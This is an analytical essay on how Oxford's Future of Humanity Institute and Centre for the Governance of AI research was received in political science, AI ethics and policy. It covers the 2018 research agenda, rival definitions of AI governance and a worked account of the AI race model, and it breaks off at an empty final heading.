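# How Oxford's AI Governance Research Was Received in Political Science, AI Ethics and Policy

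## The Oxford program, its publications and its three audiences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. From about 2017 to 2021, FHI housed the Governance of AI Program, later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where a small group led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to establish AI governance as a field of research. AI governance refers both to the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI and to the study of them, though scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. International relations scholars, AI ethics researchers and policymakers all had reason to read the group's work, but they had different questions and judged it by different standards.

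### The institute and the program inside it

FHI began with three researchers besides Bostrom and money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Its early work dealt mostly with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject after 2010, and Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute fame and donors. Anders Sandberg (2024) explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that even if engineers found out how to make AI safe, somebody would still have to see that companies and states built and deployed it safely. Dafoe joined in 2017 to work on that second problem. Sandberg was at FHI almost from the start until the end and warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, so his claims about the institute's influence call for some caution.

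Accounts differ on when the program started, probably because they count different events as the beginning. Sandberg gives 2017, the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* gives 2018, and GovAI's annual report for 2024 dates its work from 2016. According to Jolene Creighton's *Governing AI* (2018), the program grew out of an older unit, Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, Bostrom and Dafoe directed it together, and it took the name "Center" only in 2018. The University of Oxford's profile of Dafoe lists his specialism as the international politics of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution), especially the causes of cooperation and conflict between great powers.

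GovAI was never a large group. It had five full-time researchers in 2018. In 2019 it reported seven, plus 16 affiliates and collaborators. By then more than 250 people had applied for a new fellowship that took five. For 2020 it reported nine core researchers and 21 affiliates. Many affiliates had their main jobs elsewhere, including at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington.

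Most of the program's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Sandberg records two major grants to FHI, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Open Philanthropy put the 2018 awards at up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. Dafoe's group had less than this to spend, because the awards also funded a training program and biosecurity research and, according to Sandberg, much of the money stayed unspent when the Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring. The program also received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a $250,000 grant shared with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, and $450,000 that Open Philanthropy routed through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc. Critics have since questioned the funders' influence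 on the field.

From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. GovAI left the university in 2021 and became a nonprofit under the fiscal sponsorship of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Ben Garfinkel became acting director, Dafoe became president, and GovAI raised $3.8 million. FHI stayed at Oxford and shrank. In Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), staff described a slow and hostile bureaucracy, while a former senior member wrote that FHI kept hurting itself by being uncooperative. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining contracts. GovAI reported that by 2025 people from its training programs had moved to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

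### The ideas behind the work

Much of the program's writing assumes ideas that FHI had developed or helped to spread. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A simple calculation connects the two. If the future could hold N lives, then lowering the chance of extinction by p saves pN lives in expectation, and when N is enormous, even a tiny reduction outweighs most of what anyone could do for people alive now. Opponents can question whether anyone can estimate p, whether merely possible people count as much as living ones, and whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are this small.

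*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Ough traces it to Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and Will MacAskill, who started in 2009 with global poverty and the cost-effectiveness of charities. Many of the movement's members and funders later gave priority to risks from AI. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It matters to longtermists because they think it could cause extinction or bring vast benefits.

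Writers on AI commonly divide *near-term* concerns (harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination or surveillance) from *long-term* ones (risks from far more capable future systems). The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability, rights and power in existing systems, while the AI safety community works mainly on preventing severe accidents and loss of control as AI grows more capable. Even people close to the program contest this division. Carina Prunkl, a GovAI affiliate, and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge asked in a 2020 conference paper how far the two sets of concerns conflict.

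### What the group published, and for whom

The founding document was a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which expanded a July 2017 draft, defined the field and surveyed the questions it should ask. Long reports on the malicious use of AI and on China's AI strategy came out around the same time, followed in 2019 by one on American public opinion. These carried the institute's name and did not need a journal's acceptance. Journal articles took longer. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote on the balance between attack and defence in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, and Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe on strategic assets in *Security Studies*.

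The program also had six papers accepted for the February 2020 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which two computing associations run. GovAI explained in its 2019 report that computer scientists regard conference papers as a standard way to publish. A political scientist might well have taken these papers for work in progress. Beyond papers, the program produced blog and forum posts, opinion pieces in *Lawfare*, *War on the Rocks* and *Foreign Affairs*, and responses to government consultations in Washington and Brussels.

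International relations scholars were the audience closest to Dafoe's training. The *Journal of International Affairs* interviewed him about the program, and the group kept publishing on coercion, reputation and war in the discipline's journals, sometimes without discussing AI. The group's contact with AI ethics researchers came largely through conferences. In 2020, GovAI helped to organize a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Its speakers included Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Solon Barocas, all well known for work on bias and accountability. Dafoe addressed policymakers at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, while Ding and Helen Toner, a GovAI affiliate at CSET, testified to the US Congress on Chinese AI.

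A fourth audience, effective altruists, was closer to the program than the other three. Dafoe's 2020 forum post on the field's "theory of impact", meaning how such research could do good, argued from longtermist premises. It won a prize on the Effective Altruism Forum and received more votes than any other post that month. Its success there is almost no evidence of how readers who doubt those premises would receive the argument.

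Three kinds of reader outside that circle would get different things from the article on strategic assets, in which Ding and Dafoe ask what makes a good or technology deserve attention at the highest level of the state. An international relations scholar can use it without holding any view about extinction, because scholars in her field already studied what makes an asset strategic. An AI ethics researcher who studies police use of facial recognition will find little to work with, since the article is about states and their rivals, not the people whom the police stop. An official may like the framework but still need advice on what to do now, and the early program had little to offer. Jade Leung, then a researcher there, told Creighton in 2018 that the group did not yet have policy recommendations robust and concrete enough for the near term.

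The reverse was true of a guide to writing impact statements, which members of the group and colleagues published in 2020, when NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the social consequences of their papers. GovAI counted over 14,000 views of the guide, while the conference received roughly 12,000 abstracts. Machine learning researchers needed the guide immediately, but it was of no use to scholars of great-power politics.

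FHI's own standards differed again. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas at FHI "the currency was cool ideas that could improve the world." FHI's farewell page partly supports his account. It lists nine key papers on AI governance but omits the *Security Studies* article, which an international relations department would count among the program's most creditable work.

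### Measuring reception

The program's annual reports track how much attention its work received. GovAI noted that over 50 outlets covered the report on malicious use and that dozens cited the one on China. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that a survey of AI experts, which two of its associates had written with Dafoe and others, ranked 16th on the 2017 list of most discussed papers from Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research. These figures show that people noticed the work, but not whether it changed anyone's arguments or policies.

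Citation counts are better evidence of reception, since a citing author has at least connected the work with her own, but we can't tell from a count why she cited it. Sandberg says that an estimate from a neighbouring Oxford program, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's finding that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, is both widely cited and misunderstood. Syllabuses and handbooks are good evidence that a field has absorbed a text, provided the teacher or editor is outside the group. GovAI published its own syllabuses on AI and international security and on AI and China, and Zhang wrote the chapter on public opinion for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, but these are part of the program's output and so aren't evidence of its reception.

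The same difficulty affects citations generally. The 21 affiliates are spread over companies and think tanks, so a CSET brief that cites a GovAI report may be a case of one affiliate citing another. Such a citation still matters, especially if the brief later reached officials, but it is weak evidence that the ideas persuaded people outside the network. A smaller problem is that searching for Dafoe's name in international relations journals turns up citations to his work on reputation and provocation, which have no bearing on AI governance.

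The program also deserves only part of the credit for the influence of two joint reports. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report on how developers can make their claims checkable, had 59 authors. Researchers at OpenAI led it, and GovAI acknowledged that only three of the authors were its researchers and six its affiliates. GovAI claimed a larger role in the report on malicious use, which it said was incubated and largely prepared at Oxford, though that report also had authors from several other organizations.

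Databases also introduce errors. Scopus and Web of Science index mainly journals, books and conference proceedings. They cover institute reports poorly and forum posts hardly at all, so they would undercount this program's citations more than most. Google Scholar includes reports, theses and preprints, but also duplicates and student essays, and its totals change without notice. Multiple versions of a paper are a problem in every database. Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world" appeared as a manuscript in 2018 and in *Global Policy* in 2019, and citations may be split between the two.

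For the Oxford publications Google Scholar is the better choice despite the noise, on condition that every count comes from it and carries the date on which someone took it. A count from Google Scholar should never stand beside one from Scopus as if they measured the same thing. Even then the number only gives the rough size of a readership. To learn what the readers did, one has to open a sample of the citing works, drawn from international relations, AI ethics and policy writing separately, and read the passage around each citation. Three labels are enough:

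- **Use**: the citing author takes over a concept, finding or argument, and her own text would have to change without it.
- **Passing mention**: the work appears in a string of references or as background, and she could delete it at no cost.
- **Criticism**: she disputes the work's premises, evidence or framing.

Some authors borrow a concept from the Oxford work in order to attack the rest of it. Their papers count as criticism here, with a note of what they kept. Because the sample is hand-picked, it can show that a type of response exists and what reasons its authors gave, but it can't give reliable percentages.

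Official documents need a looser test, because governments often adopt ideas without citing a source. A named citation, a quotation or an invitation to testify is solid evidence, but only that officials knew of the research. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* before the UN General Assembly. This shows that the book had reached his office, but not that it affected any decision there. A shared phrase is weaker evidence, since officials and Oxford researchers may both have got it from somebody else.

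## The 2018 research agenda and the meaning of "AI governance"

Dafoe defined AI governance in August 2018, in a research agenda of some fifty pages that consists largely of questions. He wrote that the field studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", including the political, economic, military and ethical sides of that transition. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than any that existed in 2018. The definition therefore includes a goal, which is to navigate the transition well, and mainly concerns technology that did not yet exist. A scholar who spent her career on the regulation of credit-scoring software might never address the field's central question.

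Dafoe illustrates the problem with a scenario. A year from now, a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could reach superhuman ability in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These might include lie detection, cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. Nobody knows which capability will arrive first, how difficult it will be to make the systems safe, or what arrangement could keep firms and countries from racing each other. He describes the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation "along with all other high-stakes implications of advanced AI", which could include almost any subject if the stakes are high enough.

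Dafoe distinguishes AI safety, which studies how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. A footnote adds that the two categories can be treated as covering all the work needed for beneficial AI, without overlap. That leaves AI ethics without a category of its own, and some of its subjects appear under safety. For example, when Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company simply removed the label. Dafoe uses the case to show that such local patches won't scale to more powerful systems, whereas an ethics researcher would probably ask who had tested the product, on whose faces, and who was accountable for the failure.

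### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and he compares the work to building a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like learning what developers, residents and businesses want, and how their conflicts could leave all of them worse off. Studying ideal governance is like drawing up a plan for the best city they could build together.

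Research on the technical landscape asks what AI will be able to do, how soon, and what it will take to make it safe. One worry is that progress could come in jumps. Dafoe gives a toy model in which progress equals min(X, Y, Z), so the scarcest of three inputs sets the overall level. If Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0, and a single advance in X raises it to 1 at once. If both X and Y are missing, Z is an unused reserve, which he calls an overhang. An example would be large stocks of computing power that can't be put to full use without a better algorithm. Governments that watched only the overall level of progress would get little warning of a jump.

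The cost of safety matters even more for governance. Dafoe calls the safety problem easy if reliable protection against catastrophe adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system. If it adds 10 to 100 percent, the outcome depends on incentives. Companies may have good reason to build safely, as bridge builders do, or may gain one after a few accidents. Society may also muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, or profit, power and overconfidence could outweigh caution. Above 100 percent, he compares the task to a moon landing without a test launch. The higher the cost and the more valuable a lead over rivals, the more radical the institutions the world would need. Political scientists can't work out that cost by themselves, so the political research program begins with engineering.

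Dafoe divides AI politics into three levels, domestic and mass politics, international political economy, and international security, and suspects that security matters most. He asks when a state would take control of AI research, whether taxes on AI companies would drive capital abroad, and how rivals could get out of a race. One possible way out is an international body, and he describes four kinds. The mildest would only set safety standards, and he considers it feasible and almost certainly worth having. A stronger one would also rule on violations and authorize sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. A third could enforce its own rulings. The strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, like the Atomic Development Authority that American planners envisioned for nuclear materials.

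In the cluster on ideal governance, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate. He admits that this cluster is the least developed, both in his own text and in the wider field. He thinks preventing new extreme risks may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. The institutions with these powers would also have to withstand capture by a dictator and tyranny of the majority. Dafoe sees a tension between security and autonomy but does not resolve it. He also suggests that societies might find it easier to promise now to share the wealth from AI, while nobody knows who will end up with it, than to extract it later from the winners.

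For these questions, Dafoe refers readers to political scientists, who have long studied constitutions and electoral systems, and he urges the field to recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". Few disciplines would object to being invited, but the terms were more open to objection, because political scientists would be working on a problem that someone else had already defined.

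### Four catastrophes and a "negligible" literature

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to a few leaders and make their rule very hard to end.
- **Great-power war.** AI could reward whoever strikes first, or speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it.
- **Misaligned systems.** Broadly superhuman AI whose goals do not match human values could cause extinction or some other permanent loss.
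- **Value erosion.** Even if humanity escapes the rest, competition could force every actor to give up what it cares about in order to keep up with the others.

A political scientist can work on totalitarianism, war or value erosion without believing that superintelligence is near or even possible, which is probably the best argument for the agenda's appeal beyond FHI's usual readers. The risks on the list are connected by the economic idea of a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that rushes out an unsafe system keeps the profit and spreads the risk over other countries and later generations, so it will take more risk than the world as a whole would want. Dafoe infers that the right institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because by his own account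 safe superintelligence might cost more than the rest of the project combined, and good institutions could pay for the attempt without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

Dafoe explains in the preface that he concentrates on extreme risks because he is writing for "a community of scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", and he mentions effective altruists and the program's partner institutions. He does not claim that extreme outcomes are likely, or even that extreme risks are the most important ones. This makes it hard to accuse him of mistaking one community's priorities for the whole subject. The abstract, however, has no such caveat. Readers who stopped there would have learned that AI's consequences may "dwarf other global concerns" and that scholarly attention to them "remains negligible".

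The word "negligible" strengthens Dafoe's case for entering the field, because he tells researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected. Taken literally, the claim was false, since his own footnotes cite economists on automation and income distribution, security scholars on nuclear stability, and computer scientists on fairness. But there was little research on how states and companies should prepare for AI far more capable than today's.

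Political scientists with no stake in the program made milder versions of Dafoe's claim for years afterwards. Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022), in *Governing AI – attempting to herd cats?*, wrote that the effects of AI on international politics had only just begun to attract serious scholarly attention. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that research on regulation above the level of the state was still in its infancy. If that was true in 2023, Dafoe was roughly right in 2018 about international politics, though not about AI and society in general.

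### Inequality, surveillance and labour

The agenda covers several harms that critics of long-term thinking care about, but very unevenly. The section headed "Inequality" has just two sentences, in which Dafoe notes that there is a large literature on inequality and government and that somebody should review it. A later section on jobs and redistribution has more substance. Dafoe argues there that digital products cost little to copy, so a few firms can take most of a market. AI makes more products digital, and it displaces middle-class jobs whose replacements pay less. Ownership of capital is also more concentrated than the ability to work, so inequality rises as more income goes to capital. He also cites evidence that people were already responding politically to automation. Across 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, people whose jobs were easier to automate expressed more support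 for redistribution, and other studies linked automation to votes for the radical right in Europe and for Donald Trump in 2016.

Dafoe expects that cheap surveillance will primarily strengthen governments, especially authoritarian ones. Autonomous weapons could then let a dictator repress a population without the consent of his officers, who have sometimes refused in the past. But he thinks surveillance could also help states verify that others are keeping to an AI agreement, and prevent people from building technologies that might destroy the world. He hopes encryption could ease the trade-off with privacy, for example by letting police search data for evidence of a crime without being able to read the rest.

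He writes that domestic politics matters "for extreme stakes" because it affects long-run trends in democracy, shapes the governments of China and the United States as actors in AI strategy, and limits which global institutions are feasible. He considers these domestic questions less relevant if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth, arrives within ten years. The agenda treats people who lose their jobs to machines mainly as a cause of political change. This follows from the selection criteria he had announced, but it leaves some subjects thinly covered. The table of contents has no entry for discrimination, data protection or legal liability. "Regulation" appears in it once, in a section on public opinion, where one worry is that an alarmed public will push governments into "overly reactive" rules.

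### How political scientists drew the boundary

Büthe and colleagues, based mainly at the Technical University of Munich, took the opposite approach in a special issue on AI governance that they edited for the *Journal of European Public Policy*. In their introduction, they treat governing AI as a present concern, since the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, had already counted 1,459 AI policy measures among its members. They define AI carefully because legal rights depend on the definition. German works councils told Büthe that employers' associations were lobbying for a narrow definition in the EU's AI Act. Under such a definition, employees would have a say over the machine learning component of a workplace system but not over the rest of it.

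Büthe and colleagues differ most from Dafoe over what to govern. They hold that the primary goal is to get better outcomes from particular uses of AI, not to steer the technology's development. In their example, many countries restrict the analysis of medical data because insurers and employers could use it against people with high health risks, but the restrictions also hold back research on rare diseases. They suggest it might be better to allow the analysis and forbid the abuse, by banning insurers from refusing coverage on health grounds and punishing those who do. This works where someone can identify the abuse, prohibit it and repair the damage. In Dafoe's scenario of a lab on the verge of superhuman AI, a regulator who waited for a harmful use might act too late. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether a society can recover from the worst harms, and neither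 side argues this point against the other.

Büthe and colleagues do not cite the 2018 agenda, but they do cite other work from Oxford. They mention Ding and Dafoe's article on strategic assets in passing, in a list of new research on AI and international politics. They also say that some writers "categorically reject AI", and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman as examples. This describes them poorly, because the race model shows how competition can tempt developers to skimp on safety, and Bostrom's circle expected enormous benefits from AI if people could control it.

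The two approaches are closer on one point than either group seems to have noticed. Büthe and colleagues warn of "system effects", a term from the political scientist Robert Jervis. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, the United States required new tankers to have double hulls, and some captains responded to the extra protection by sailing faster and taking more chances. A doctor or judge with an AI adviser might likewise become careless because the machine seems so thorough. Dafoe had pointed to a similar kind of risk in 2018, one that comes from many agents interacting rather than from a single faulty machine, but his example was an unintended nuclear war.

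Tallberg and colleagues, most of them at Stockholm University, cite the agenda among earlier calls for research on AI governance in general and say that theirs complements it. That alone would be only a courteous mention, but they cite it again for the claim that rivals who see large gains from being ahead may neglect safety, and they use this danger to help explain why a failure of global governance would be serious. They also draw on the historical work of Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe on nuclear arms control, and repeatedly on Matthijs Maas, whom Dafoe thanked in 2018.

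Tallberg and colleagues define global governance as regulation beyond the nation-state, whether regional or worldwide. Their scope is narrower than Dafoe's because it excludes most domestic policy, but also broader because it includes any kind of AI. Dafoe opened with a lab and a coming breakthrough, whereas they mention Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued 400,000 wrongful welfare debts, and a Dutch algorithm that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. They could also study rules that did not exist when Dafoe wrote. According to a Council of Europe inventory, international organizations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. Tallberg and colleagues describe the result as a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution, and they want to know how power, interests and ideas shaped it.

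On the normative side, Tallberg and colleagues add a concern with procedure. Dafoe asked which institutions would serve humanity's common values and also be acceptable to powerful stakeholders. Tallberg and colleagues ask whether the rules are made democratically and whether the results are just, and they found surprisingly little research on this. Two of the three exceptions they list are papers by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who also co-wrote the article. Suppose the United States, China and a few companies agreed on an inspection system that prevented a war. It might be politically stable, which Dafoe requires of an ideal arrangement, but most of the people living under it would have had no part in writing it.

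Another difference concerns governments' own use of AI. Tallberg and colleagues point out that public agencies already use it to assess welfare claims, profile suspects and look for fraud. These uses raise the question of who should regulate such systems, and also whether officials may govern with them at all. Dafoe comes close to the second question when he discusses surveillance and repression in the 2018 agenda, but the danger he describes there is a lasting dictatorship, not an unfair decision by an ordinary welfare office.

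### The restatement in the *Oxford Handbook*

Dafoe revised the definition in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, splitting it into a descriptive and a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, AI governance means the rules and institutions that shape AI. In the normative sense, it means the hope that these will lead to good decisions, meaning effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Under the older wording, a harmful law hardly seemed to count as governance, and the split fixes this. The new definition also covers the work of scholars who only want to count or explain the rules. The chapter keeps the sentence about humanity's transition to advanced AI, but now calls it "one formulation" of what the field studies.

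Dafoe argues for an "expansive" field because he thinks AI will change society as widely as the industrial revolution did and that lessons from one problem carry over to others. The four risks reappear in altered form. Inequality, which had two sentences under its own heading in 2018, is now listed first, together with political turbulence and authoritarianism, because workers who lose economic power may also lose political power. He also relates misaligned AI to the difficulty societies have always had in keeping corporations, armies and political parties in line with the interests they are supposed to serve, and he thinks social scientists should be able to advise engineers on it.

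The chapter has more theory than the agenda. Dafoe considers AI as a general purpose technology like electricity, an information technology like the printing press, and an intelligence technology, a category in which he includes bureaucracies and markets. He then proposes testing institutional fit by identifying who bears a problem's side effects and checking whether an existing body covers the right territory and subject, represents the people affected, and has the competence and influence to act. Self-driving cars do fairly well on this test because traffic safety agencies already exist and mostly need new methods. He expects much more trouble where no suitable body exists or the issue touches an old social conflict.

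One of Dafoe's examples of trouble comes from a central topic in AI ethics. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. As Dafoe explains, later researchers showed that some such disparity is unavoidable whenever predictions are imperfect and the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The software finds 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. That means it wrongly flags 20 percent of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, but only 5 percent of the 80 in the second. Equalizing those rates would make the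 groups unequal on another measure.

Dafoe concludes that algorithmic bias is hard to govern because society has not agreed on what fairness requires. This is a sensible use of the mathematics, and it makes bias a subject for AI governance. Some AI ethics researchers would still find it too even-handed, since the mathematical result does not address who chose the software, whether courts should use such predictions at all, or why the groups' recorded rates differ. Dafoe soon moves on, giving rivalry between great powers well over twice as much space as domestic conflict. He ends by suggesting that such rivalry and ever more powerful technology may be incompatible with humanity's long-run flourishing.

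### Broader or narrower?

Whether this work broadened the idea of AI governance depends partly on the comparison. It is clearly broader than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Dafoe recommends as an overview of the field. It adds industrial policy, taxation, public opinion and the design of constitutions, all of which can be studied without a theory of machine minds. Compared with the European debate on regulation, it adds great-power politics and systems that did not yet exist. At least one of these additions was taken up elsewhere. Tallberg and colleagues included the danger of an AI race in a mainstream agenda for research on global governance, and they credited Dafoe for it.

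The case that Dafoe narrowed the field rests on how he ranked subjects, not on what he left out. Some writers call AI transformative only if it would rival the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others use the word for any reorganization of an industry. Dafoe chose a definition in between, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", and explained the trade-off in a footnote. A broader definition would let the field learn from the larger conversation about AI, most of which was not about revolutionary change, but it might also take "our eyes off the most important impacts". On this view, the regulation of hiring software is a legitimate subject but a possible distraction, and a young researcher who took the advice seriously would lean toward studying more radical changes.

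The preface at least explains the agenda's selection of problems, but GovAI's online summary does not. The summary is meant to orient researchers to "the space of important problems in AI governance", where Dafoe had written "plausibly important", and it does not mention extreme risks or the readers who give them priority. Someone who came to the agenda through the summary could easily mistake one community's selection of problems for a neutral survey of the field. Dafoe partly corrects this in the *Handbook* chapter, where he says that only part of the field gives priority to extreme and existential risks and asks the field to welcome people with other motives.

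The narrower meaning does not seem to have displaced the others. Four years after the agenda came out, Büthe and colleagues defined their subject without it and filled a special issue with work on standards, public preferences and self-driving cars. Tallberg and colleagues knew the agenda and borrowed from it, but built their own framework on older theories of international organization. These two articles, from Munich and Stockholm, are a small sample, and both come from Europe, where legislation on existing AI was already far advanced. But they show that established scholars felt free to ignore the Oxford definition or borrow from it selectively. The definition probably had the most influence on people who entered the field through the Oxford program's fellowships, reading lists and funders, and who had no older definition to compare it with.

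## Work on AI races and strategic assets, and its readers in international relations

International relations scholars who never read the research agenda could still encounter Oxford's ideas about AI in other work. In 2013, four years before Dafoe arrived, FHI published a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. The model assumes that the first true AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. Dafoe's group later wrote about strategic assets, attack and defence, and China. This later work mostly doesn't depend on that assumption, and it uses concepts that security scholars already knew. If the idea of superintelligence put political scientists off, they should have received the later work more warmly than the model.

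### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

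A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

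Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows either capability, each expects to win half the time. When a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε to the victories it would have had anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both teams take full precautions and the stronger one wins safely.

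If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium becomes s = c/(1 + e), or c/2 in this case. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker 0.5. The stronger team still wins, and the chance of disaster is now 25 percent. A weak team takes more risk because it rarely wins, so it rarely faces the consequences of its own poor precautions.

If both capabilities are public, the weaker team can threaten to drop every precaution, which would give it a score of 1. It has nothing to lose, because with e = 1 defeat is as bad as disaster. To match that score, the stronger team can have a safety level of at most 0.5, and at that level its victory ends in disaster half the time.

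These figures belong to one particular pair of teams. Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
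| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

According to the abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, but the formulas only partly support this. Complete ignorance is always safest, but with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, two teams are safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues explain this in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Adding teams also usually increases the danger. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

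The result about information applies only to information about capability, because teams in the model never observe each other's precautions. It could easily mislead an arms control specialist, who would normally want rivals to know more about each other. Inspectors who checked that a rival was really testing its systems would provide a different kind of information, and the formulas give no reason to think that this would do harm. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and warn that secrecy about capabilities could hinder trust.

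The model's results also depend heavily on how much capability a team must give up to be safe. With µ = 2, a team taking full precautions gives up the equivalent of half the greatest possible capability. With µ = 10, it gives up a tenth, and the danger almost disappears unless capabilities are public. Dafoe later made roughly the same point in words, distinguishing safety that requires little sacrifice in performance from safety that requires a lot.

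### What later modellers took from it

The model came out in *AI & Society* in 2016, and people who study races formally still use it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is built on the model's teams, scores and payoffs, and adds a proposal from Dafoe's group that AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. A team that expects a share of the winner's profits has less reason to fear defeat, so such a promise should work much like a reduction in enmity.

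*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft that GovAI hosted after leaving the university, comes closer to the interests of political scientists. Its model has two states instead of teams of developers, and the technology endangers both. How much the states cut corners depends, among other things, on how sharply safety and performance conflict and on who is ahead. Scholars of international relations would recognize these actors, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had written about "teams" and left open whether they meant firms, laboratories or governments.

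*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim, made by supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by speeding up, whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that one country's race makes its opponents more likely to race too. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports a central assumption of this argument, that a country in a race will sacrifice some safety for speed, and the paper lists them among those who have argued for it.

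Armstrong and colleagues assumed, rather than showed, that safety slows a team down. They defined a team's score as its capability minus its safety level (c − s), and then worked out how much safety competitors would give up. A critic who thinks that reliable systems also win contracts, or that careful teams waste less time on failures, could accept every formula in the paper and still expect no race to the bottom.

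Later papers continued to cite the model, including *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) list it beside economists' models of races from the 1980s. Economists had studied competition for a prize long before anyone at Oxford applied the idea to AI. All of these recent papers circulated as preprints, so they are better evidence that theorists of AI risk read the model than that political scientists did.

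### Objections to the language of races

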